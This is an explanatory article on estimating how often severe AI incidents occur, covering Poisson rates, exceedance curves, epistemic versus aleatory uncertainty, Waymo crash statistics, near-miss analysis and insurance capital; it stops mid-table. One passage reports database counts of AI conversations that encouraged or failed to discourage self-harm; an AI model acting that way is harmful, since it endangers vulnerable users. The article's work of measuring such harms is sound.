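# Epistemic uncertainty and event variability in estimates of rare AI incidents

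## What does it mean to say that an AI incident happens once in so many years?

Governments and insurers often describe a rare disaster by how often it happens, such as a flood once a century or a great earthquake once every several centuries. People have begun to ask for the same kind of number for artificial intelligence, namely how many years pass, on average, between incidents in which an AI system does severe harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the practical uses of such a number.

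An estimate like "once in twenty years" has two kinds of uncertainty that the phrase doesn't show. *Event variability*, often called aleatory uncertainty, is the irregularity in when events occur and how large they are, which would remain even if we knew the true rate. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the rate, how severe the events tend to be, or whether the model behind the estimate is right.

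### Rates, exposure and return periods

Suppose a country has had two severe AI incidents in four years, where "severe" means a loss of 10 million dollars or more. The *rate* is the expected number of events per unit of time, and the simplest estimate is two divided by four, or 0.5 a year. The *return period* is one divided by the yearly rate of events at or above a stated size, or two years in this example. This calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

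A rate can also be measured against *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an event could occur, such as miles driven, queries answered or hours worked. Suppose AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) work 5 million hours a year in the country and cause all the severe incidents. Then 0.5 incidents a year equals one incident per 10 million hours. If firms double the hours and the agents stay equally safe per hour, the yearly rate doubles and the return period drops from two years to one. A return period in years therefore depends on both how safe the system is and how much it is used, so it can shorten even when the risk per hour hasn't increased.

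To get from a rate to a probability, one needs a model of how events arrive. The usual starting point is the *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently of each other at a given rate. If λ is the yearly rate and t the number of years, then

P(exactly n events) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a "100-year" event, λ is 0.01, and the chance of at least one event in any given year is about 1 percent. Over 100 years, λt equals 1, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The chance of no events in that century is about 37 percent, the chance of exactly one is also about 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. The process is also memoryless, so a century without an event does not make one more likely the next year. Half of the gaps between events are shorter than 69 years.

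Rates and probabilities are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when small. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the yearly probability of at least one event is 0.00995. At 0.5 a year it is 39 percent, and a rate can be 2 a year although no probability can exceed 1. The word "frequency" can also mislead. *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk* (2009) examines two senses of it: the average number of events a year, and the reciprocal of the mean time between failures. The two are equal in a Poisson process with a constant rate. But for a part that always wears out after exactly ten years, the second sense gives a frequency of 0.1 a year, even though the part has no chance of failing in its first year.

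### From one size of event to all sizes

A return period depends on the severity threshold chosen, so people who work on disasters prefer to give an *exceedance curve*, which shows, for each size of loss, the yearly probability that a loss exceeds it. Here is one for losses from a single incident in the invented country.

| Loss at least (dollars) | Incidents a year | Return period | Chance of at least one in a year |
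|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 6 months | 86% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 100 years | 1.0% |

The first and last columns give the curve. Each row also counts the incidents in the rows below it. The 0.5 incidents a year in the second row include the 0.1 in the third, so incidents between 10 and 100 million dollars occur 0.4 times a year.

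Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built such a curve from a list of scenarios, recording what can happen in each, how likely it is and how much damage follows. They ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst. They were partly arguing against the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. One loss of a billion dollars a century and one loss of 10 million dollars a year both average 10 million a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept", and that a single curve is not big enough either, for a reason that is easiest to see with coins.

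### Two coins

When a coin is known to be fair, there is nothing left to find out about it, but nobody can predict the next toss. The number of heads in ten tosses will scatter around five, and all of that scatter is event variability.

A second coin is drawn at random from a box that holds two kinds in equal numbers, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. The chance of heads on the next toss is again 50 percent, the average of the two cases, so for a bet on a single toss it makes no difference whether the coin is fair or from the box. Over ten tosses, the fair coin gives exactly five heads about 25 percent of the time. The coin from the box does so less than 3 percent of the time, because its results cluster around two or eight heads. The first toss is also evidence about which kind of coin was drawn, so a head raises the chance of a second head from 50 to 68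 percent, whereas with the fair coin it stays at 50 percent.

Kaplan and Garrick used a coin toss to distinguish frequency from probability. In their usage, a *frequency* is the outcome of repeated trials, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment, and a *probability* is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The share of heads in 10,000 tosses is uncertain, so we need a probability distribution to describe it, with some probability that the share is near 20 percent and some that it is near 80 percent. The mean of this distribution is the probability of heads on the next toss, but we cannot recover the distribution from its mean, because many distributions have the same mean. Kaplan and Garrick called this the "probability of frequency" framework, and they thought the long quarrel between frequentists and subjectivists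 about the meaning of probability came mostly from using one word for two ideas.

### One curve for each possible world

If the same course of action could be repeated a great many times, a record of how often disasters caused damage of each size would give an exceedance curve in terms of frequency. Nobody has this record, so nobody knows the true curve. An analyst can instead draw a curve for each possible state of the world and give each curve a weight. Event variability is the spread along any one curve, and epistemic uncertainty is the spread between the curves.

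For the invented country, three possible worlds might look like this. The entries are incidents a year at or above each loss.

| Loss at least (dollars) | Mild world (weight 50%) | Middle world (25%) | Bad world (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 million | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.01 |

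The last column repeats the average rates from the earlier table. A reader who sees only those averages cannot tell whether the analyst knew the rates or averaged over three very different worlds, just as one toss cannot distinguish the fair coin from the coin in the box. A billion-dollar incident has a return period of 1,000 years in the mild world and about 36 years in the bad world. The analyst can also use the table to make the kind of statement Kaplan and Garrick recommended, such as "I am 75 percent confident that billion-dollar incidents happen no more often than once in 100 years."

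Natural-hazard analysts work in the same way. In *Quantifying uncertainty in Probability of Exceedence (PE) curves*, slides for a workshop at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, Jonathan Rougier drew one flood curve for each of five candidate climates. He weighted the curves 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 percent and merged them into one, a step he labelled "quite contentious". He also named three sources of epistemic uncertainty that he considered obvious: too few simulated events, ignorance about the hazard itself (such as the future climate), and ignorance about how much water a given storm brings to a given bridge. He wondered whether the last was the largest.

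For a turbine, Kaplan and Garrick could define the true frequency by imagining one power plant that runs for millions of years. This thought experiment works a little less well for AI, because it is less clear what it would mean to run this year's AI agents, with this year's users, for that long. The frequency is still useful, but only as an idealisation.

Analysts can report uncertainty using three terms. A 90 percent *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that covers the true value in 90 percent of repeated uses. This does not mean that the one range the analyst has calculated contains the true value with a probability of 90 percent. A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior (what the analyst believed beforehand). With the weights above, the rate of severe incidents has a 75 percent probability of lying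 between 0.25 and 0.5 a year. A *predictive probability* is the probability of a future event after averaging over everything uncertain about the rate. In the three-world example, the probability of at least one severe incident next year is about 37 percent. This is slightly below the 39 percent for a rate known to be 0.5, because in the bad world some of the extra incidents fall in years that would have had one anyway.

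### What counts as an incident

None of this arithmetic means anything until someone has decided what to count, and the two best-known public collections decide differently.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of documented events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. As a rough test, a system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. In a near harm, something outside the system stopped a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. The database uses the term "issue" for what other authors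 call a hazard, a harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that cause actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the near miss is therefore an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD's own monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events according to these definitions. Even its output is hard to state as a frequency,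 because the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives both "around 10" and "on average 30" incidents and hazards a day.

The choice of definition can change a count considerably. An early coding of 100 records listed as incidents in the AI Incident Database found that 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. A definition that requires actual harm would include 41, or up to 85 if every unclear case turned out to be harmful. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025.

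The return period also depends on how severe an event must be to count. The database includes incidents as minor as a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension. Perset and Aranda add a category of serious incidents, which includes deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a higher category of AI disasters, which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. But they leave each jurisdiction to assess seriousness, so two countries could publish different return periods for "serious AI incidents" from the same events.

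Even with a definition and a threshold, it may be unclear what counts as one event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composites, one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The count therefore rose sixfold in a year if the unit is a database entry, and at least five-thousandfold if it is a harm.

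Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable harm is meant, and what period is covered. Exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, is most often missing. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

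The two severe incidents in four years need to be defined in the same way. Suppose each was a single incident that caused actual harm, with a loss of at least 10 million dollars, so near misses don't count. Suppose also that both came from AI agents that worked a steady 5 million hours a year in one country. "Once in two years" then has a definite meaning, but two events are weak evidence for that rate.

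## What can a few events, or none, tell us about a rate?

Even if the true rate in the invented country were 0.5 severe incidents a year, a four-year period would contain exactly two incidents only 27 percent of the time. It would contain none about 14 percent of the time, and four or more about 14 percent of the time. The record could therefore easily have come from a different rate.

Suppose an analyst gave the mild, middle and bad worlds weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent before looking at the record. The chance of exactly two incidents in four years is 18 percent in the mild world, 27 percent in the middle one and 15 percent in the bad one. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching chance and rescales the products to add up to 100 percent. The new weights are 47, 34 and 19 percent, so four years of data have changed them little.

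### An interval without a prior

The rate could of course be any positive number, and an exact confidence interval takes all of them into account. It keeps every rate under which two incidents would not be surprising. Write μ for the expected number of incidents in four years, which is 4λ. The upper end of the interval is the value of μ at which the chance of seeing two or fewer incidents has fallen to 2.5 percent:

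e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ = 7.22

The lower end is the value at which the chance of seeing two or more has fallen to 2.5 percent:

1 − e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.242

Dividing by four years gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 to 1.8 incidents a year, or a return period of about 0.55 to 16.5 years. The agents worked 20 million hours in that time, so the interval is equivalent to 0.12 to 3.6 incidents per 10 million hours. In both units, the upper limit is about 30 times the lower limit.

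An "exact" interval is calculated directly from the Poisson probabilities. Because counts are whole numbers, such intervals usually cover the true rate somewhat more than 95 percent of the time. The common shortcut, which takes the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, works badly for so few events. For two incidents in four years, it gives a range of −0.19 to 1.19 incidents a year, but a rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is a third lower than the exact one.

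Twenty incidents in 40 years would give the same estimate of 0.5 a year with a much narrower interval, 0.31 to 0.77. But nobody will observe one generation of AI agents for 40 years. The interval from the two incidents assumes that they were independent, and it is too narrow if they shared a cause.

### What a prior adds

An analyst needs a prior to assign probabilities to values of the rate λ. A common choice when little is known is the *Jeffreys prior*, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data can distinguish nearby values of the rate. For a Poisson process watched for t years, the information is t/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ. The main advantage of the Jeffreys prior is that analysts reach the same conclusions whether they work in rates or return periods.

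The chance of two incidents in four years is proportional to λ² e^(−4λ). Multiplying this by the prior gives the posterior, the distribution of the rate after seeing the data:

p(λ | data) ∝ λ^(−0.5) × λ² e^(−4λ) = λ^(1.5) e^(−4λ)

This is a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate parameter 4, which is the number of years observed, not the incident rate. Its mean is 2.5/4, or 0.625 incidents a year, and its median is 0.54. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.10 to 1.6 a year.

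The shape acts as a number of events and the second parameter as a number of years. The record supplied two events and four years, so the Jeffreys prior adds half an event and no time. Adding half an event to two raises the mean by a quarter, though it would hardly matter if there were 200 events. A flat prior, which treats all rates alike, adds a whole event and gives a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 4.

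| Method | Incidents a year (95% range) | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence interval | 0.06 to 1.8 | 0.55 to 16.5 years |
| Credible interval, Jeffreys prior | 0.10 to 1.6 | 0.62 to 9.6 years |
| Credible interval, flat prior | 0.15 to 1.8 | 0.55 to 6.5 years |

The three methods give nearly the same upper limit on the incident rate, but their lower limits differ by a factor of 2.5. Two events provide little information about very low rates, so the lower limit depends more on the method. The flat prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it gives the range from 100 to 101 incidents a year as much weight as the range from zero to one, and so favours high rates before any events are observed.

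People who study natural hazards sometimes have better evidence for a prior, such as physical measurements. In *Uncertainty Modeling for Disaster Loss Estimation*, Wong, Chen and Dong gave the rate a normal or lognormal distribution instead of a gamma. For earthquakes, where records are short compared with the time between events, geological evidence such as how fast a fault slips can inform the distribution's mean and spread. For hurricanes, they had no such measurements and had to rely on counts of past storms. AI incidents look more like hurricanes in this respect, but the counts are much smaller.

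### No events at all

Suppose instead that the country had gone four years without a severe incident. The simplest estimate of the rate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the record still limits how high the rate can be. The chance of no events in t years is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5 percent gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/t = 2.996/t ≈ 3/t

If no incidents occur over a period of length t, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about three divided by t, a result known as the *rule of three*. Four years without an incident give an upper bound of about 0.75 a year, which corresponds to a lower bound of about 16 months on the return period.

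Four years without an event set no matching lower limit on the rate, and so no finite upper limit on the return period. A rate of one event in a thousand years fits the data very well, one in a million years fits slightly better, and a rate of zero fits best. With the Jeffreys prior, the lower end of the 95 percent credible interval corresponds to a return period of about 8,000 years, but that limit comes from the shape of the prior near zero, not from the four years of observation.

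### Driverless cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial with a probability R of going well, they found the number of failure-free miles n needed for confidence C:

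n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95 percent, this comes to 275 million miles, which is the rule of three in another form. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 percent confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles.

Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20 percent would require observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In the invented country, 96 severe incidents at 0.5 a year would take 192 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND's model and two similar ones relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.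 The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for zero failures, and the bell curve is accurate enough at 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. The robotaxi company Waymo instead accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, used the rule of three to estimate that it would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. His statistics were sound, but the fleet grew far faster than he had assumed. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so about 50 million of those miles came in the last three months.

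That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but there were fatal crashes during those miles. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, two of them before the end of June. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. A comparison with the human rate still has to include such deaths, because that rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

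Two events in 271.3 million miles give an exact interval of 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human fatality rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which is well inside that interval. To show a rate below 1.09 at the same confidence as before, a fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 578 million miles, and one with three needs about 711 million. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because the human figure counts people killed on all roads in the country, while the Waymo figure counts crashes, mostly in a few cities. Waymo says it has too few miles to publish a separate comparison for fatalities.

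The data are now sufficient for less severe outcomes. Per million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 0.29 crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 1.61. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, it reports 55 fewer than expected (95 percent), which implies about three where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact interval for three events extends to 8.8, which is still far below 58.

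Waymo had no crashes of this kind in three cities, and it lists each as a 100 percent reduction. The rule of three gives quite different upper bounds on the crash rate in those cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

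In Los Angeles the bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, and human drivers covering the same distance would have had no events about 15 percent of the time. In Austin the result depends on the type of interval. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which is below the human rate there. With a two-sided 95 percent interval, which Waymo uses, the 3 becomes 3.7 and Austin's bound rises to 0.175, just above the human rate.

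These comparisons also call for caution because the company made them itself and, as the experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times pointed out, its cars have so far driven mostly in mild weather. The figures don't cover the whole industry, since researchers can compute crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this limit by comparing the mix of crash types instead, but that method gives no rates. Waymo can bound its rate of serious crashes only because it knows its exposure, whereas counts of AI incidents usually come without exposure data.

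### Borrowing from similar systems

Small samples produce odd results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. It is more plausible that Austin resembles the other cities and had some bad luck than that the cars drive unusually badly there.

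A *hierarchical model* makes this judgement in a systematic way. It gives each city its own rate, but treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates from the data. The estimate for each city is then a compromise:

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average of the group)

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the city's exposure, and K is the typical random scatter within a city divided by the true variation between cities. Actuaries call Z the credibility of the city's own record. It rises from zero toward one as the record gets longer or as the true differences between cities get larger.

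Suppose that severe-incident rates in countries comparable to the invented one average 0.25 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 12 describes them, so K is 12 years. The country's own four years get a weight of 4/16, and the pooled estimate is about 0.31 incidents a year, instead of the 0.5 from its own data alone. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.10 to 0.64. Its upper limit is about six times its lower limit, compared with 15 times under the Jeffreys prior. In practice the analyst would also be unsure of the group's average and spread, so pooling would narrow the interval less.

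The gain depends on the assumption that the country is a typical member of the group. If its firms give agents far more freedom than firms elsewhere, pooling pulls the estimate in the wrong direction while narrowing the interval. Jang (2026) addressed this problem for driverless cars in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applying a hierarchical model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Even with that many crashes, each city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and partial pooling predicted much better than treating the cities separately. But a standard hierarchical model gives as much influence to data from a city with different streets and weather as to data from a similar one. Jang therefore gave more influence to similar cities, using a measure of similarity learned from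 road and crash data. He estimated that detecting the benefit of this refinement would require about twelve cities.

There are also too few groups to determine how much they differ. When Jang used a standard, loose prior for that spread, the predictions for a new city ranged over several orders of magnitude, so he chose a tighter one. That choice is reasonable, but some of the precision in the result comes from the tighter prior rather than from the crash data.

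Pooling across time raises the same question, because each software release may change the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Waymo still combines all releases for most of its comparisons, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Jang gives each release its own effect in the model, a compromise between combining the releases and analyzing each one separately.

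### Near misses as evidence

The invented country's definition of a severe incident excludes near misses, which keeps the count clear but discards information. If an agent starts to send $50 million to the wrong account and a clerk stops it, the loss is zero, but the event is still relevant to the rate of severe losses.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied such events since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to examine reports of failures and mishaps at reactors. Analysts start from what broke and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse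 plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nothing had leaked through the hole, but the analysts put the added probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the time observed gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose the invented country recorded 32 dangerous situations in four years, including the two that became severe incidents. Analysts judge that 12 of them, including both incidents, each had a 10 percent chance of becoming severe, and that the other 20 each had a 1 percent chance. The probabilities add up to 1.4, so the estimated rate is 0.35 a year. The two incidents are counted at 10 percent each, even though they happened, because counting them as certainties alongside the near misses would count some of the same risk twice.

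Because this estimate rests on 32 events instead of two, the random error from counting falls from about 70 percent of the estimate to about 25 percent. The method reduces the effect of event variability but adds epistemic uncertainty about the analysts' probabilities. If those probabilities are all a third of their true values, the estimate will also be a third of what it should be, and observing more near misses will not reveal the error.

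This is often worthwhile for a reactor, because engineers know the layout of the safeguards and have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. For AI agents, an analyst would have to estimate how often a tired clerk misses a suspicious transfer, or whether a second model would have caught what the first one missed. The method requires that people report near misses reliably. It also requires that severe incidents develop through situations somebody would recognise as dangerous, because an accident that happens in an entirely new way has no precursors to score.

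### Records that only survivors can read

A clean record is especially hard to interpret when the event would have left nobody to keep the record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that humanity is likely to underestimate the rate of such events from its own past. They considered asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions. However common these are, anyone looking back will find that their planet's recent history did not include one bad enough to prevent their existence.

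The rule of three shows how large the effect could be. Suppose catastrophes occur at rate λ and a fraction q of them leave no observers. Anyone who looks back can find only the others, which occur at rate λ(1 − q). If we take the existence of observers as given, t clean years put a bound on that lower rate alone:

λ ≤ 3 / (t (1 − q))

If nine in ten catastrophes leave no observers, a record without catastrophes gives an upper bound on their rate that is ten times higher than the usual one. If no catastrophe leaves observers, the record gives no bound, because any observer would see such a record whatever the rate.

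The main reply is that survival is itself evidence. The chance of getting through t years without a fatal catastrophe is e^(−λqt), which is higher when the rate is low. The chance of also seeing no survivable one is e^(−λ(1−q)t). Their product is e^(−λt), the same expression that underlies the ordinary rule of three, so the shadow disappears. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports this reasoning. A prisoner who is still alive after many marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas argued in the 2024 working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow does not bias estimates in the way its proponents claim.

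The disagreement is about whether observers should take their own existence as given before they compare rates, or treat it as evidence about the rates. The reply seems the stronger position when there is one planet and one history. It is less clear-cut if there are very many planets, because some observers will then have clean records whatever the rate is, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason in that case. The question matters only at the far end of the exceedance curve, for events severe enough to remove the people who would have counted them. It doesn't affect the two incidents in the invented country, because a loss of 10 million dollars leaves almost everyone around to report it.

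## Does the separation matter if a decision needs only one probability?

Suppose an insurer in the invented country considers a policy that pays 10 million dollars if at least one severe incident occurs next year. Two incidents in four years, combined with the Jeffreys prior, gave the rate a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate parameter 4. Averaging the chance of a quiet year, e^(−λ), over this distribution gives

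P(at least one incident) = 1 − (4/5)^2.5 ≈ 0.43

The insurer's expected payout is therefore 4.3 million dollars. It would be the same if the insurer knew the true rate and that rate implied a 43 percent chance, so the width of the distribution makes no difference for this policy.

### A single bet

The same is true of any single bet. Let p be the unknown chance of the event, and suppose an action has utility u₁ if the event happens and u₀ if it doesn't. Averaging over everything one believes about p gives

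E[p u₁ + (1 − p) u₀] = E[p] u₁ + (1 − E[p]) u₀

Only the mean of p is left. This holds for cautious people too, because u₁ can be as bad as they like.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached this conclusion using the failure of nuclear plants as his example. He stressed that consistency requires using the mean of p, not the median that some analysts had suggested. The two can differ widely. Suppose a firm buys an AI agent, and engineers put the probability that it has a hidden flaw at 10 percent. The agent's chance of causing a severe incident at the firm in a year is 0.1 percent if it is sound and 10 percent if it is flawed. The median chance is 0.1 percent, but the mean is 1.09 percent. An insurer that set its price by the median would collect less than a tenth of what it should expect to pay in claims.

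The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of a method for assessing earthquake hazards, gives the example of a coin flip. Before the flip, uncertainty about the result is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the result exists but nobody has seen it. A rational person would accept the same bets at both moments. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that quantifying how unsure analysts are about their probabilities, as official guidance urges them to do, has no value for people who must take a final action on the information they have now.

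The argument is correct for one event and one final decision, but decisions about AI incidents often involve several years, many copies of a system, or a chance to revise them later.

### Ten years instead of one

Let N be the number of severe incidents in the next t years. The forecast is E[λ]t, and its error has two parts:

N − E[λ]t = (N − λt) + (λt − E[λ]t)

The first bracket is luck, the gap between what happens and what the true rate would lead one to expect. The second is the analyst's mistake about the rate. To get the variance of N, square both sides and average. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because at any given rate the luck averages to zero. That leaves the *law of total variance*:

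Var(N) = E[Var(N | λ)] + Var(E[N | λ])

In a Poisson process, the mean and the variance of the count are both λt, so

Var(N) = t E[λ] + t² Var(λ)

The first term is event variability and the second is epistemic uncertainty. In the invented country, the rate has a mean of 0.625 and a variance of 2.5/4², or about 0.156.

| Years ahead | Event variability | Epistemic uncertainty | Total variance | Epistemic share |
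|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.78 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 21.9 | 71% |
| 40 | 25 | 250 | 275 | 91% |

Over one year, event variability makes up 80 percent of the variance, which is why the insurer's one-year policy looked so harmless. Over ten years, 71 percent of the variance is epistemic. The two parts are equal at four years because the record is four years long. With the Jeffreys prior, uncertainty about the rate accounts for more of the variance than event variability whenever the forecast period is longer than the record.

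The epistemic term grows with t² because the error in the estimated rate is the same every year. If the true rate is 0.2 a year above the estimate, the forecast is too low by 0.2 incidents after one year and two after ten. Chance variation partly cancels because some years have more incidents than the rate implies and others have fewer.

The effect on probabilities can be much larger than the effect on the variance. If somebody treats the mean rate of 0.625 as known, the chance of ten years without a severe incident is e^(−6.25), or 0.2 percent. Averaging over the rate gives

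P(ten quiet years) = (4/14)^2.5 ≈ 4.4%

or about 23 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that the rate is low. At 0.1 a year, for instance, more than a third of decades would be quiet. The same thing happens at the bad end, where the chance of 15 or more incidents in ten years is 0.2 percent with the rate treated as known and 6 percent after averaging.

Even the right one-year probability gives the wrong ten-year figure if the years are treated as independent. The chance of a quiet year is 57 percent, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of the correct 4.4 percent. The years are not independent for someone who doesn't know the rate, because a quiet first year makes a low rate more plausible and raises the chance of a quiet second year to 63 percent. After nine quiet years, the chance that the tenth is quiet is 83 percent. Multiplying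 these ten rising probabilities gives 4.4 percent.

Howard stated the general rule. The probability that an event happens a given number of times in n similar trials depends on the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ. The mean is enough for one trial. For two trials one also needs the variance, because the chance that both events happen is

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

### Ten countries and a hundred firms

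The calculation is the same for ten years in one country as for one year in ten countries, if all ten run the same agents for the same number of hours. Whether covering ten countries spreads an insurer's risk depends on what the countries have in common.

Suppose each severe incident costs the insurer the same amount. Tsanakas explains in *Insurance solvency under parameter uncertainty* that regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep the chance of insolvency over a fixed period very low, for example at most 0.5 percent in a year. The last column below shows how many incidents the insurer must be able to pay for to meet that standard.

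| The ten countries' rates | Expected incidents | Variance | Incidents to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.625 each | 6.25 | 6.25 | 14 |
| Unknown and unrelated to each other | 6.25 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Unknown but the same everywhere | 6.25 | 21.9 | 24 |

The expected cost is the same in every row. Uncertainty about ten unrelated rates adds only one incident to the capital requirement, because overestimates in some countries offset underestimates in others, while uncertainty about one rate shared by all the countries adds ten. Covering more countries would not help much in that case. With n countries, the variance of the average number of incidents per country is 0.625/n + 0.156, and the second term stays the same however large n is.

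Venter and Sahasrabuddhe (2012), in *A Note on Parameter Risk*, warned actuaries about this mistake. If a model leaves out the error in its estimated parameters, a substantial part of the possible loss will wrongly appear to diversify away as the insurer adds up its policies. Insurers' data also provide some evidence that the correction matters. *Parameter Uncertainty in the Collective Risk Model* modified a standard actuarial model, in which the total loss is the sum of a random number of claims of random size, to allow for uncertainty in both the expected number of claims and their sizes. On a very large sample of individual policyholders, the modified model was significantly more accurate, though it did not fit perfectly. Simulations in the same paper indicated that an analyst must combine the records of several policyholders to measure this uncertainty accurately, so two incidents from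 a single country are probably too few.

Suppose 100 firms buy the possibly flawed agent. Either all the copies have the flaw or none do, and incidents at different firms are otherwise independent. On average, 1.09 firms will have a severe incident in a year. The average would be the same if the agents were unrelated and each had a 1.09 percent chance of a severe incident, but the distribution around it would be very different.

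| Firms with a severe incident | Unrelated agents | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 81% |
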